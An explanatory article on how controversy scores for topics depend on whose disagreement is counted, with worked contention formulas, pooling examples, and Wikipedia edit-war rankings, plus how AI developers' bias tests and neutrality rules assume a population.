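# Whose disagreement counts: how controversy scores for AI systems depend on the reference population

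## What is a controversy score, and what do AI systems use it for?

A controversy score is a number or label that describes how contested a topic, post or question is. Researchers compute these scores from opinion polls, votes, edit histories and paid annotators' labels. People who build AI systems use them, or rougher judgments of controversy, to flag content, to decide when an assistant should present several views, and to pick questions for tests of political bias. Every score describes disagreement within some group of people, and the same question can score very differently in another group.

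Rystrøm (2023) remarks in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, an audit of Delphi, that gun control is controversial in the United States and barely debated in Denmark. Delphi is a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained to imitate crowdsourced moral judgments. The remark is an illustration and is not supported by Danish polling. Suppose a program must give the question "Should gun laws be stricter?" one controversy score from 0 to 1. A score near 1 may suit the United States and a score near 0 may suit Denmark, but the average fits neither country. Pooling everyone in both countries gives roughly the American score, because the United States has more than fifty times as many people. The program's makers must decide whose disagreement they want to describe before they can choose a score.

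Controversy scores can also differ between groups within a country. Rystrøm suggests that Democrats find gay marriage uncontroversially good while Republicans may find it more contentious, which would give the question a different score for each group.

Computer scientists have mostly not specified whose disagreement they are measuring. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) reviewed earlier computational work and found that nearly all of it treated controversy as a yes-or-no property or a single quantity. Most of it gave no definition and assumed one global value, although pollsters routinely break their results down by race, gender and other groupings. A single value is practical because a classifier needs one right answer per item to learn from, and Rystrøm grants that a universal definition suits prediction tasks better. But it can't describe ordinary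 cases in which a topic is controversial in one group and not in another. Many scientists insist that there is no controversy over climate change, meaning among scientists, while members of the public hold wildly different opinions about it. Both observations can be true because they concern different people. In a companion paper, *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan propose asking whether climate change is controversial to a particular group instead of whether it is controversial in general.

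### Whose disagreement, and who gets counted

An *item* is whatever gets a controversy score, such as a topic, an article, a post, a question, or a prompt to a chatbot. A *stance* is a person's position on an item. The *reference population* is the group whose agreement or disagreement the score should describe, such as Danish adults or the users of one website.

People can also have no stance, either because they have never heard of the topic or because they know of it but take no side. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues treat neither group as being in conflict with anyone. Their formula for *contention* starts from the chance that two randomly chosen people hold conflicting stances. In the Danish half of the example, "barely debated" is ambiguous. Danes might nearly all agree about guns, they might mostly have no view, or they might be evenly split but not care enough to argue. In the last case,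 a poll would reveal a disagreement that had gone unnoticed in public life.

To deal with that last possibility, Jang and colleagues add *importance*, the share of a population that an item affects or concerns. They compare the Brexit referendum with "The Dress", a 2015 photograph that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Both divided the people who paid attention to them, so a score based on disagreement alone would rate them similarly, even though only the referendum affected the fate of whole nations.

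Researchers rarely count the whole reference population. They reach people through a *sampling frame*, which is a list or channel such as a set of telephone numbers, a website's visitors, or the workers registered with a crowdsourcing service. A mismatch between frame and population is easy to overlook when the numbers are large. For American opinion, Rystrøm relies on ISideWith, a website that asks visitors political questions and tells them which candidates or parties they match. Some of its questions have several million responses. But its visitors chose to come, and users of online platforms tend to be younger, richer and better educated than the general population, so Rystrøm warns that the site is probably not representative even of the United States. More visitors of the same kind would not make it more representative. A representative poll of only two thousand adults has results that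 apply, within its margin of error, to the population from which the pollster drew the sample.

The gap can be even wider on social media. Jang and colleagues infer stances on Brexit from hashtags such as #voteleave and #strongerin. Anyone in the world with an account could post those hashtags, but only registered voters could vote in the referendum.

Finally, a *rater* is someone a researcher or company recruits, usually for pay, to label items for a dataset. Some controversy scores measure how much the raters themselves disagree, while others rely on raters' reports of disagreement among other people.

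### Where the scores come from

There are five main routes to a score:

- A pollster asks a sample of people for their stances. A near-even split gives a high score and a lopsided one gives a low score, with "no answer" standing for no stance.
- People vote. A referendum can serve as a survey of everybody who turned out, and the upvotes and downvotes on a post do something similar for the users of a platform.
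- Editors fight over a text. On Wikipedia, for instance, a program can count how often contributors undo one another's changes to an article.
- Several raters label the same item, say as "offensive" or "acceptable", and the score rises with the spread of their labels.
- Raters read an item and guess whether people would argue about it.

Polls, votes, edit conflicts and spreads of labels show what people themselves think or do, and a score computed from them is *measured disagreement*. A score computed from guesses about other people is *perceived controversy*.

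A dataset can record that a statement is controversial without recording among whom. Suppose a rater in Texas reads the sentence "The government should require a licence for every firearm" and the question "Do people argue about this?" She correctly answers yes, thinking of her neighbours, the news and the last election, all of them American. The dataset records her answer but not that she was thinking of the United States. A developer in Copenhagen who later trains a filter on the dataset finds firearm licences labelled controversial, with no indication of where.

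A Danish rater would find the same question harder. He might answer no if he thinks of Danes, but yes if he thinks of the American news he watched last night. Two Danish raters who agree on every fact about both countries could therefore give opposite labels without either being careless. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues note that earlier researchers found it hard to get annotators to agree on the label "controversy". Failing to specify a population may be part of the reason, although the word is vague enough to cause disagreement even when the population is stated.

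Raters can also agree that a topic is controversial while sharing the same view on it. Ten Texan raters might all answer that people argue over firearm licences while all ten hold the same stance on licences. Their perceived controversy is then as high as it can be, and the measured disagreement among them is zero. Both numbers are correct, because the first measures the raters' impression of the country around them and the second measures how much the ten disagree with each other.

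Perceived controversy still has advantages. Asking raters to guess is inexpensive, they don't have to reveal their own politics, and the method works even for an hour-old post that no pollster will ever ask about. A developer can also partly fix the problem by naming a population in the question ("Do people in Denmark argue about this?"), though raters then have to know something about Denmark. Measured disagreement always has a population, the people whose stances were counted, but it may be the wrong one.

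### Flagging and ranking posts

Social platforms want to know which posts will start arguments so they can review them, show them to fewer people or warn whoever posted them. In *From Static Analysis to Audience Dissemination*, Ding, Yang and Zhang (2026) describe a research prototype that scores short videos for controversy to help platforms manage risk. They criticize mainstream methods for still treating controversy as a fixed attribute of the content, and they try to simulate an audience instead.

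Their system first runs three checks with a language model, on the video, on the comments, and on both together. If the three verdicts agree, the process stops. If they differ, the model uses a description of the video and its thirty most-liked comments to generate a panel of simulated viewers, each with a social role, a motivation and a core stance. These viewers discuss the video, correct or rebut one another, and revise their opinions. Finally, the system turns the material into an explanation and a score from 0 to 25, and labels the video controversial if the score is at or above the midpoint. Because a new video has no comments, the system uses the most-liked comments from the three videos with the most similar titles.

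This is a step away from the global score, since the calculation now includes some kind of audience. The panel represents people who comment on such videos. The system keeps only the most-liked comments, so the panel favors opinions that other viewers liked and may miss objections from a small minority. For a new video, the panel reflects the audiences of three other videos. Because a language model simulates every panel member, the score is closer to perceived controversy, as estimated by the model, than to measured disagreement. Ding and colleagues tested the system on Chinese videos with Chinese comments, so a platform that used it elsewhere would need some reason to think that the panels resembled its own viewers.

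When commenters and viewers do not find the same things controversial, the platform makes errors in both directions. If Americans comment on a clip of a man cleaning a hunting rifle but the viewers are Danes, a filter may hold the clip back over a dispute the Danes are not having, and the man who posted it loses his audience unnecessarily. A clip that caused no dispute at home can also go out unflagged to a country where it causes real trouble. A platform that uses the same score to rank posts, without removing any, makes the same errors, but they are harder to notice.

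### Deciding when an assistant gives several views

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude constantly has to judge whether a question has one answer or several defensible ones. This judgment requires only a label, "contested" or "settled", rather than a number, and the assistant may apply the label even if nobody has written it down.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, states that Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". The passage does not specify whose consensus, though Anthropic acknowledges there that what people consider appropriate on divisive subjects may vary across regions and cultures. More concrete guidance appears in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which reproduces some of the character traits that the company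 has trained into its models since early 2024. One of them commits Claude to discussing different perspectives, without taking sides, on controversial topics "such as abortion rights, gun control measures, political parties, immigration policies, and social justice", but does not specify a country. According to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, published ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, the company reinforces this training with instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, which would include conversations with users in other countries, such as Denmark.

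OpenAI (2025) has a related rule in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. On topics with multiple perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant views and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. The rule does not specify whose acceptance counts, but the choice of population affects both how many views an answer covers and how much space each one gets. For example, a view held by one in ten Americans and by half the people of another country would get a sentence in an answer based on the American population and half the page in an answer based on the other country's.

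OpenAI tells the assistant to go by the evidence on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, regardless of what any population thinks. The reference population matters for the many other moral and political questions, such as euthanasia, which is OpenAI's own example.

Using the wrong reference population can produce a false controversy. A Danish user who asks about gun laws, for example, gets the American debate, in which a position with hardly any support in Denmark appears to be one of two main sides. The wrong population can also produce a false consensus, when a question divides the user's country but looks settled to the people who wrote the guidance or labelled the training data. The false consensus is probably harder for users to catch, because they get no hint that another view exists, whereas they can ignore an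 unnecessary second view.

### Choosing questions for political-bias tests

To test a model for political bias, a developer needs questions that people disagree about. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. OpenAI took the topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from culturally salient issues such as gender roles and parenting. This selection amounts to a controversy score with two values, depending on whether a topic is included in the test.

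The topics are American, and so are the liberal-to-conservative scale and some of the wording. One sample question is why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from "the southern border", a phrase that makes sense only to a reader who already has the United States in mind.

OpenAI acknowledges that bias can vary across languages and cultures and describes its work on American English as a starting point. In its early results, the main forms of bias, such as voicing a personal opinion or covering only one side, are consistent across regions, which the company takes as a sign that its framework generalizes globally. Those forms may well be the same everywhere, but the result doesn't establish which topics a test in Denmark or India should cover. A model could be balanced on the American list of topics and still be one-sided on a dispute that the list omits. Treating the result as proof that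 a model is neutral everywhere would assume that American disputes can stand in for everyone's.

Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own test, which covers 150 topics with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives. The company focused mainly on current US political discourse and did not assess how its models perform in international contexts. It also counted every pair equally, but suggested that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion or some other measure of salience. The test would then reflect how important a topic is as well as how much people disagree about it. These weights would also need their own reference population. Gun control, for example, would presumably get much less weight in a Danish version than in an American one.

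## How does the choice of population change the score?

A controversy score represents a population by the share of people who hold each stance and the share who hold none. These shares differ between populations, and the score's formula can magnify the difference, hide it, or reverse the ranking of two questions. The contention measure of Dori-Hacohen and colleagues is a good worked example because each step has a plain meaning.

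### Two people drawn at random

Suppose everyone has a stance on a yes-or-no question, with a share p of the population saying yes and the remaining share q saying no. If we draw one person at random, put them back, and draw again, the chance of a yes followed by a no is p × q, and so is the chance of a no followed by a yes. The two answers therefore differ with probability 2pq. If 70% say yes, that is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

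Even an evenly split population only reaches 0.5, because half the time both draws land on the same side. With k stances held by equal numbers of people, the second person matches the first one time in k, so the highest possible value is (k − 1)/k. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues divide by this maximum to make every score run from 0 to 1. For two stances the result is

contention = 4pq

which is also the form that Rystrøm gives in the Delphi audit. A 50–50 split scores 1.00, 60–40 scores 0.96, 70–30 scores 0.84, 80–20 scores 0.64 and 90–10 scores 0.36.

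Errors in who gets counted change the score most when a population is near consensus and least when it is evenly split. If the true share is 50% and a sampling frame misses it by ten points, the score falls only from 1.00 to 0.96. If the true share is 90% and the frame gives 80%, the score nearly doubles.

The contention score for the Brexit referendum depends on which voters are counted. Across the whole electorate, 51.9% of voters chose to leave the European Union, which gives a contention of 1.00 after rounding. In Gibraltar, a British territory at the southern tip of Spain that voted in the same referendum, 95.9% of voters chose to remain, which gives a contention of 4 × 0.959 × 0.041 = 0.16.

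Questions with more than two stances need more care because the divisor depends on k. Suppose a population splits evenly between two answers, and then one person in a thousand switches to a third. The divisor rises from a half to two thirds, and the score falls from 1.00 to 0.75. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues don't give this example, but they warn that the rescaling complicates comparisons between issues with different numbers of stances. It would also complicate a comparison between two countries if a stance existed in only one of them. Using one fixed list of stances for both countries keeps the divisor the same.

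### People with no stance

The random draws still include people without a stance, and any pair with one of them has no conflict.

In the 2016 US presidential election, contention over the two main candidates was 0.89 among voters. An estimated 41.1% of eligible voters did not vote, and when Dori-Hacohen and colleagues added them as people with no stance, the score fell to 0.31. They report both figures but not the calculation that connects them. Counted this way, two people can disagree only if both voted. At 58.9% turnout, that is 0.589 × 0.589 = 35% of pairs, and 35% of 0.89 is 0.31. The score is proportional to the square of turnout, so halving turnout would cut it to a quarter.

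Clinton won 48.2% of the vote and Trump 46.1%, so 4pq gives a score of almost 1.00 if we count only their supporters. It gives the published 0.89 if we also count people who voted for other candidates, treating them as having no stance between Clinton and Trump (4 × 0.482 × 0.461 = 0.89). The election therefore has three defensible scores: 1.00 among supporters of the two main candidates, 0.89 among everyone who voted, and 0.31 among everyone who could have voted.

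The way third-party voters were counted affected contention most in Utah. With only Trump and Clinton as stances, Utah's contention was nearly the lowest of any state. When Dori-Hacohen and colleagues counted the other candidates as stances too, it was the highest in the country, because Evan McMullin, an independent, took 21.3% of the state's vote.

The score of 0.31 is hard to interpret because it could describe either a divided country where many people didn't vote or a country with full turnout that split eleven to one. Publishing the share of people with no stance next to the score would distinguish the two cases. Not voting is also weak evidence of having no view. Some non-voters surely preferred one candidate, and a poll that asked them would probably have produced a score above 0.31.

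The same squaring gives local disputes scores near zero in large populations. If a planned dam evenly divides opinion in a district with 1% of a country's people, and nobody elsewhere has heard of it, contention is 1.00 in the district and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 in the country. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues describe this kind of case: a topic can be extremely controversial in a tight-knit community while the rest of the world is oblivious or apathetic. A developer who scores topics for a national or worldwide population will find hardly any such disputes, however bitter they are.

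### Importance

Contention doesn't measure how much is at stake. "The Dress" scored 0.88 in a BuzzFeed poll with 3.5 million responses, almost the same as the presidential election among voters and not far below Brexit.

Jang and colleagues separate these cases by multiplying contention by importance, the share of the population that the topic affects. They measure contention only among the people affected, and importance across the whole population. Suppose, with invented figures, that a referendum affects 90% of people and splits them evenly, for a contention of 1, while a photograph affects 0.1% and has a contention of 0.88. The referendum then scores 0.90 and the photograph about 0.0009. Importance also depends on the reference population. Brexit, for example, affects a far larger share of people in Britain than in Denmark.

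It is hard to decide whom a topic affects. In the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Models for Identifying and Explaining Controversy*, Jang (2019) offers three readings: the people who hold a stance on the topic, the people who discuss it, or the people who are aware of it. The choice greatly changes the result. Counting people who discussed the topic makes Brexit only about twice as important as "The Dress", with 885 Wikipedia editors against 473 and 604,100 sampled Twitter users against 286,900. To estimate awareness, Jang counted the articles that Google News returned, which were 23.5 million for Brexit and 1,880 for "The Dress", a ratio of 12,500 to 1.

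All three readings measure attention more than consequences. A person can lose a job over a referendum without having posted about it, and Jang concedes that clickbait headlines can inflate counts of news readers. There is also little evidence so far that importance improves a score. Jang and colleagues ranked Wikipedia articles by contention among their editors and checked the ranking against 1,551 articles already known to be controversial. Multiplying contention by importance raised the result from 0.649 to 0.660, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same step lowered the result for an older score, based on edit wars, from 0.649 to 0.630.

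People who hold no stance can lower both contention and importance, so multiplying the two can count their absence twice. For example, if "affected" means "holds a stance" and the people who voted in the US election count as affected, multiplying their contention by their share of eligible voters gives 0.89 × 0.589 = 0.52. Starting instead from the contention of all eligible voters gives 0.31 × 0.589 = 0.18, which counts nonvoters twice because they had already lowered the contention score. Neither product appears in the papers, but the difference between them shows why a published score should state the population used for each factor.

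### Adding populations together

Two populations can each be nearly united and still be highly contentious when counted together. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues point out that this is common in conflicts between groups, but they give no formula for it. The formula below follows from their definition by ordinary algebra and is not a result from their paper.

Let everybody hold one of two stances. Population i supplies a share wᵢ of all the people, and a share pᵢ of its members says yes. The pooled share of yes is the weighted average P = Σ wᵢpᵢ, and the pooled contention is 4P(1 − P). Adding and subtracting the weighted average of the squared shares, Σ wᵢpᵢ², and collecting terms gives

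4P(1 − P) = Σ wᵢ · 4pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 4 · Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − P)²

The sum before the plus sign is the weighted average of each population's own contention, or *within-population disagreement*. The term after it is four times the weighted variance of the yes-shares. This term is zero when all the populations have the same yes-share and grows as the shares move apart, so it measures *between-population disagreement*. Statisticians split variance into the same two parts when they compare groups.

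In an invented example, 95% of people in country A want shops to close on Sundays, but only 5% in country B do. In both countries, 70% favour lowering the voting age.

| People counted | Sunday closing | Voting age |
|---|---|---|
| Country A alone | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Country B alone | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| A and B in equal numbers | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 90% from A, 10% from B | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Within each country, the voting age is much more contentious than Sunday closing. If the two countries are pooled equally, Sunday closing scores higher, with a total of 1.00, of which 0.19 comes from disagreement within the countries and 0.81 from the difference between them. If A supplies 90% of the people, the difference between the countries contributes only 0.29, the total for Sunday closing drops to 0.48, and the voting age scores higher again. Sunday closing scores higher whenever A supplies between about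 28% and 72% of the people.

The weights often come from a sampling frame that nobody chose with the weights in mind. A crowdsourcing service with nine workers from A for each worker from B would produce the bottom row of the table, and one with equal numbers would produce the row above it. Neither score for Sunday closing measures disagreement within A or within B. A score of 1.00 is right for a body that must set one rule for both countries, but badly wrong for an assistant answering a shopkeeper in A.

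The formula assumes that everybody has a stance. Suppose instead that A splits evenly on a question and people in B have never thought about it. Contention is 1.00 in A and 0 in B, an average of 0.50, but a pool with equal numbers from each scores 0.25, because only a quarter of pairs come entirely from A. Pooling therefore raises the score above the average of the two groups when they disagree with each other, but lowers it below that average when one group is engaged and the other is indifferent.

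### "Controversial" between countries and within them

Some researchers use "controversial" for disagreement within a population, and others use it for differences between populations. Rystrøm's scores describe disagreement among Americans. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) averaged answers to 19 moral questions within each of 55 countries in the World Values Survey. They classed topics as controversial or widely agreed upon according to how much these averages varied between countries. Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024) had used the same method in *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards*.

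That method would give Sunday closing a controversy score close to the maximum and treat the voting age as fully agreed, although three in ten people in both countries object to the change. Meijer and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority perspectives. The method also weights all countries equally regardless of size, so the implied reference population is a set of countries rather than people. That suits a study of cultural differences, but a developer who used the resulting list to decide when an assistant should give several views would leave out questions that divide every country in the same way.

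Both studies also describe replacing "don't know" and missing answers with zero before averaging, which can distort the averages because the scale runs from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). If everyone who answers picks 5 and a fifth of the sample doesn't answer, the average becomes 4, and the country looks more disapproving than anyone who answered. Mohammadi and colleagues say the replacement keeps non-responses from influencing the averages, but as described, it would make non-responses lower them. Some of the apparent distance between countries could then reflect differences in how many people declined to answer.

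In practice, more of the disagreement is usually within countries than between them. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 1.14 million people and placed them on four broad dimensions. After correction for measurement error, differences within countries accounted for 88% of the variation in economic left–right views, 76% in social liberalism, 75% in anti-elite sentiment and 58% in commitment to democracy. Country averages therefore miss most of the disagreement on all four. Each dimension combines answers to many questions, so a single question could divide people differently, as Sunday closing does.

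Two populations can also have similar average opinions but different levels of disagreement. Israel and South Korea have nearly the same average on social liberalism, but opinion is more spread out in Israel, with a standard deviation of 0.78 compared with 0.30 in South Korea. Ibrahim and colleagues matched the two countries on the number of surveys and roughly on the number of questions answered, so uneven data is unlikely to explain the difference. They still treat country figures on this dimension as a ranking rather than exact measurements, because the questions worked differently across regions.

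### Comparing a poll with three raters

A plain contention score from a national poll of two thousand people isn't comparable with one from a post labelled by three raters, even if the raters were drawn at random from the same population.

The plain score is too low on average for small groups because it draws two people with replacement. The same person can be drawn twice, and nobody holds a stance that conflicts with their own. In a group of n people, the second draw repeats the first one time in n, so the plain score averages (n − 1)/n of the true value. That is two thirds with three raters, four fifths with five, and 99.95% with two thousand respondents. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects this. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues say in a footnote that drawing without replacement gives very similar results except in extremely small populations. They don't work out the correction, which is standard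 statistics, but a panel of three or five raters is small enough to need it.

If a population splits evenly, its true score is 1.00. Three raters drawn at random from it all agree a quarter of the time, which scores 0, and otherwise divide two to one, which scores 0.89. The average is 0.67, and someone who compared it with a poll might conclude that the raters disagreed less than the public. The correction turns each 0.89 into 1.33 and brings the average back to 1.00. No single post can have a true score of 1.33, so the correction is useful for comparing whole datasets but not for judging single items.

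Researchers who work with graded ratings apply the same correction when they divide by N − 1 to compute a variance. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) does this for three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language, which have roughly 4, 11 and 5 ratings per item, respectively. Without the correction, their variances would be about 25%, 9% and 20% too low, which would make hate speech look more divisive than it is relative to the other two.

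The correction accounts for how many people answered but not for who they were. Combining sources can also create spurious disagreement. In the data of Ibrahim and colleagues, Icelanders who answered the national election study are 0.78 standard deviations away from those who answered the European Social Survey. Without an adjustment, Iceland appears to have the most divided public in the world, because the pooling formula counts the gap between the two surveys as between-population disagreement even though both sampled the same country.

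### Graded opinions and strength of feeling

The usual form of contention treats every pair of different stances as equally opposed. That is reasonable for Leave and Remain, but many opinions lie on a scale. Suppose six raters judge whether each of two posts is offensive, answering 0 for no, 1 for maybe or 2 for yes. On the first post, three raters answer 0 and three answer 2. On the second, two raters give each answer. If the three answers count as separate stances, the second post has the higher contention, 1.00 against 0.75, although its raters' answers are closer together. The variance, calculated with N − 1, reverses the order, with 1.2 for the first post and 0.8 for the second.

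Zhang and Çöltekin report a real item that split its raters three to three in this way, an April Fools' joke about Donald Trump and fake news. They propose an *opposition index* to find such items, which is twice the share of raters in the smaller of the two extreme groups, multiplied by the share of raters who are not in the middle. It gives 1.00 for the post with two camps and 0.44 for the evenly spread one. They designed it for items with few ratings, because standard tests for two separate peaks become unstable with about five raters. But the index can be too low in small samples. With three raters from an evenly split population that never uses the middle answer, it averages 0.50 instead of the true value of 1.00.

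Another remedy is to let stances conflict to different degrees. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues suggest a value between 0 and 1 for each pair of stances, and the general model of Jang and colleagues uses a probability of conflict. If neighbouring answers conflict half as much as opposite ones, the post with two camps again scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.44 before rescaling. Someone has to choose these values, and they may not suit every population. Support for civil partnership and support for marriage for same-sex couples could be nearly the same position in one country and bitterly opposed in another.

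The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of population. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three measures of division: how widely opinions spread, whether they form two peaks, and whether people's positions on one dimension correlate with their positions on another. They found that the three measures rank countries almost independently, so a country can be near the top on one measure and far down on another.

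Contention also gives strongly and weakly held stances the same weight. Two populations that split evenly both score 1.00, even if people in one care far more about the topic. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues suggest conviction as a further dimension but do not measure it. Jang's thesis lists it alongside contention, importance, popularity and endurance (how long a dispute lasts), and proposes measuring it on social media through emotional language, the number of vocal users, or how exclusively people repost their own side. Those signs exist only for people who post. A developer who took stances from a national poll and conviction from social media would be combining two populations in one score, and the platform's most active users would most influence how heated each topic appeared.

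## What counts as controversial among the users of a platform?

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so researchers can measure disagreement among its editors without surveying them. In *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues (2014) used these records to rank articles in ten language editions (English, German, French, Spanish, Czech, Hungarian, Romanian, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew) by how hard editors had fought over them. The data run from the start of each edition to March 2010.

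### Scoring an edit war

In an edit war, editors repeatedly undo one another's changes. Yasseri and colleagues compute a score, M, from the history of a single article:

1. Find the reverts. When a new version of the article is identical to an earlier one, whoever saved it has undone somebody else's edit.
2. Keep only mutual reverts, meaning pairs of editors who have each reverted the other. One-way reverts are routine, because editors use them to remove vandalism.
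3. Weight each pair by the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on the article. Vandals rarely make many edits before an administrator bans them, so a clash between a vandal and a veteran gets a small weight, and a clash between two veterans gets a large one.
4. Drop the pair with the largest weight, so that a personal feud can't dominate the score.
5. Add the remaining weights and multiply by the number of editors who have worked on the article.

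If N is an editor's edit count and E is the number of editors, then

M = E × Σ min(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

where the sum covers every mutually reverting pair except the top one. Suppose 40 people have edited an article and three pairs have reverted each other, with weights of 50, 20 and 10. Dropping the 50 leaves 20 + 10 = 30, and 30 × 40 gives an M of 1,200. If only the top pair had fought, M would be zero, however long they kept at it.

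Unlike contention, M has no upper limit, excludes people who read without editing, and almost never falls, so an old quarrel still counts after the editors have settled it. M also grows with the size of the edition. English Wikipedia had 19 million editors in the study and Hebrew Wikipedia had 200,000, so the same M would mean different things in each. Yasseri and colleagues therefore compare the hundred highest-scoring articles in each edition rather than the scores themselves.

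A simpler method is to use the articles that editors have flagged as controversial. In an interview for the Oxford Internet Institute's *Edit wars! Measuring and mapping society's most controversial topics* (2013), Yasseri says that these flags are usually right but miss many disputes, especially in smaller editions. Researchers still use them. *What did Elon change?* (2025), for example, compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its model Grok. The average similarity between the two was 0.73 for articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics and 0.82 for other articles. The first figure covers only disputes that Wikipedia's editors chose to list, and Grokipedia could treat unlisted disputes differently.

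People also need to check automatic counts of conflict. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) searched English Wikipedia for fights over scientific papers, which they defined as at least two editors adding or removing the same citation three or more times within seven days. When they read 100 of the events their program found, only 33 were real disputes, mostly because the citation records were faulty. After they compared the article text before and after each edit, 88 of a new sample of 100 were real. M avoids this problem because it uses the article text directly. Its designers also checked it against human judgment in six languages.

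### What ten editions fought over

The three most contested articles in each edition show how local many of the fights were:

| Edition | Most contested articles, up to March 2010 |
|---|---|
| English | George W. Bush; Anarchism; Muhammad |
| German | Croatia; Scientology; 9/11 conspiracy theories |
| French | Ségolène Royal; Unidentified flying object; Jehovah's Witnesses |
| Spanish | Chile; Club América; Opus Dei |
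| Czech | Homosexuality; Psychotronics; Telepathy |
| Hungarian | Gypsy Crime; Atheism; Hungarian radical right |
| Romanian | FC Universitatea Craiova; Mircea Badea; Disney Channel (Romania) |
| Arabic | Ash'ari; Ali bin Talal al Jahani; Muhammad |
| Persian | Báb; Fatimah; Mahmoud Ahmadinejad |
| Hebrew | Chabad; Chabad messianism; 2006 Lebanon War |

Of the 100 most contested English articles, 67 were not on the German, French or Spanish lists, and 88 of the Spanish 100 were not on any of the other three. The four lists held 350 different articles. Of these, 309 appeared on only one list, and two, Jesus and Homeopathy, appeared on all four.

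Yasseri and colleagues then compared three groups of languages: the four above, three from Central and Eastern Europe, and three from the Middle East. Seven articles appeared in all three groups: Israel, Adolf Hitler, The Holocaust, God, Atheism, Europe and Evolution. An article qualified if it was on at least one list in each group, so these seven were not necessarily contested in all ten languages.

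The overlap is much greater for broad subjects than for individual articles. Yasseri and colleagues sorted the 1,000 listed articles into ten categories, which covered all but 26 of them. Politics made up 25% of the articles, places 17% and religion 15%. English editors fought over George W. Bush, French editors over Ségolène Royal and Hungarian editors over Viktor Orbán. A developer who scored the topic "national politicians" would find it contested nearly everywhere, but would find mostly local disputes if they scored each politician separately.

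Some categories were heavily contested in only one or two editions. Five of the ten most contested Spanish articles were about football clubs, while the Czech list had several on sex and gender. Matching articles by title misses some overlap between editions, because the same subject can be contested in two editions under slightly different titles.

### Missing from a list

An article's absence from a top-100 list is weak evidence that editors agreed about it. *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues, 2012) found about 12,000 articles above its threshold for controversy in English Wikipedia, so a list of 100 covers less than 1% of them. Global warming made the English, German and French lists but not the Spanish one. It could have ranked just below the top 100 in Spanish, or Spanish-speaking editors could have agreed about it, or few of them could have cared enough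 to fight over it.

Moderation also affects the lists. Yasseri says in the Oxford interview that moderators step in very soon in some editions, while in others an edit war can go on for a long time without them. An edition with quicker moderators would then get a lower score than another whose editors were equally divided. In a badly run edition, a low score could even reflect the suppression of one side. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) recounts how far-right editors captured the governance of the Croatian edition but not the Serbian one. Editors who leave or lose their accounts can't revert anybody, so such a takeover might lower M while readers remained as divided as before.

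The lists are also old. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still reprints the top-ten table based on the 2010 data. Some of those disputes have probably faded, as Yasseri predicted in 2013 for the article on George W. Bush. Since M hardly ever falls, an article whose dispute has faded would stay on the list until others overtook it.

### A language edition is not a country

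The football clubs in the Spanish edition's top ten come from Mexico, Spain, Argentina and Peru, so the list combines disputes from at least four countries and can't be used to derive a score for Argentina alone. Similarly, the Portuguese edition's five most contested articles tied to a place were all tied to Brazil, and four of them were about football teams, so they reveal very little about Portugal.

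English Wikipedia has the most widely scattered editors. In *Circadian Patterns of Wikipedia Editorial Activity*, Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész (2012) estimated where its editors lived from when they edited. They derived a typical daily rhythm, with a low at around six in the morning, from ten editions whose editors appear to live close together. They then found the mix of time zones that best reproduced English Wikipedia's rhythm. Only around half of its editing appeared to come from North America. The estimate is rough and old, and it assumes that people in different regions edit at similar times of day, but it is enough to show that the English list is not a measure of American opinion.

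The English list doesn't represent the world either. Yasseri and colleagues expect globally disputed themes to appear on it because so many people edit in English as a second language. The top ten does include Jesus, Muhammad and Global warming, but it also includes George W. Bush, the United States and a list of employees of an American wrestling company.

A Wikipedia edition may have few contributors from the largest country that speaks its language. The Chinese government blocks Wikipedia on the mainland, so the Chinese edition mostly reflects contributors from Taiwan, Hong Kong and overseas communities, as Chen (2026) points out in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*. A developer who used it to estimate what people in mainland China dispute would be measuring a different population.

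### How a few editors can make a score

M gives editors influence in proportion to their persistence. Suppose two articles have 100 editors each. On the first, three regulars with 300 edits apiece have all reverted one another, which makes three pairs with a weight of 300. Dropping one pair and multiplying by the number of editors gives 600 × 100 = 60,000. On the second, all 100 editors have made five edits each and form 50 mutually reverting pairs, so the score is 49 × 5 × 100 = 24,500. The first article scores more than twice as high, although its dispute involves only three editors rather than all 100.

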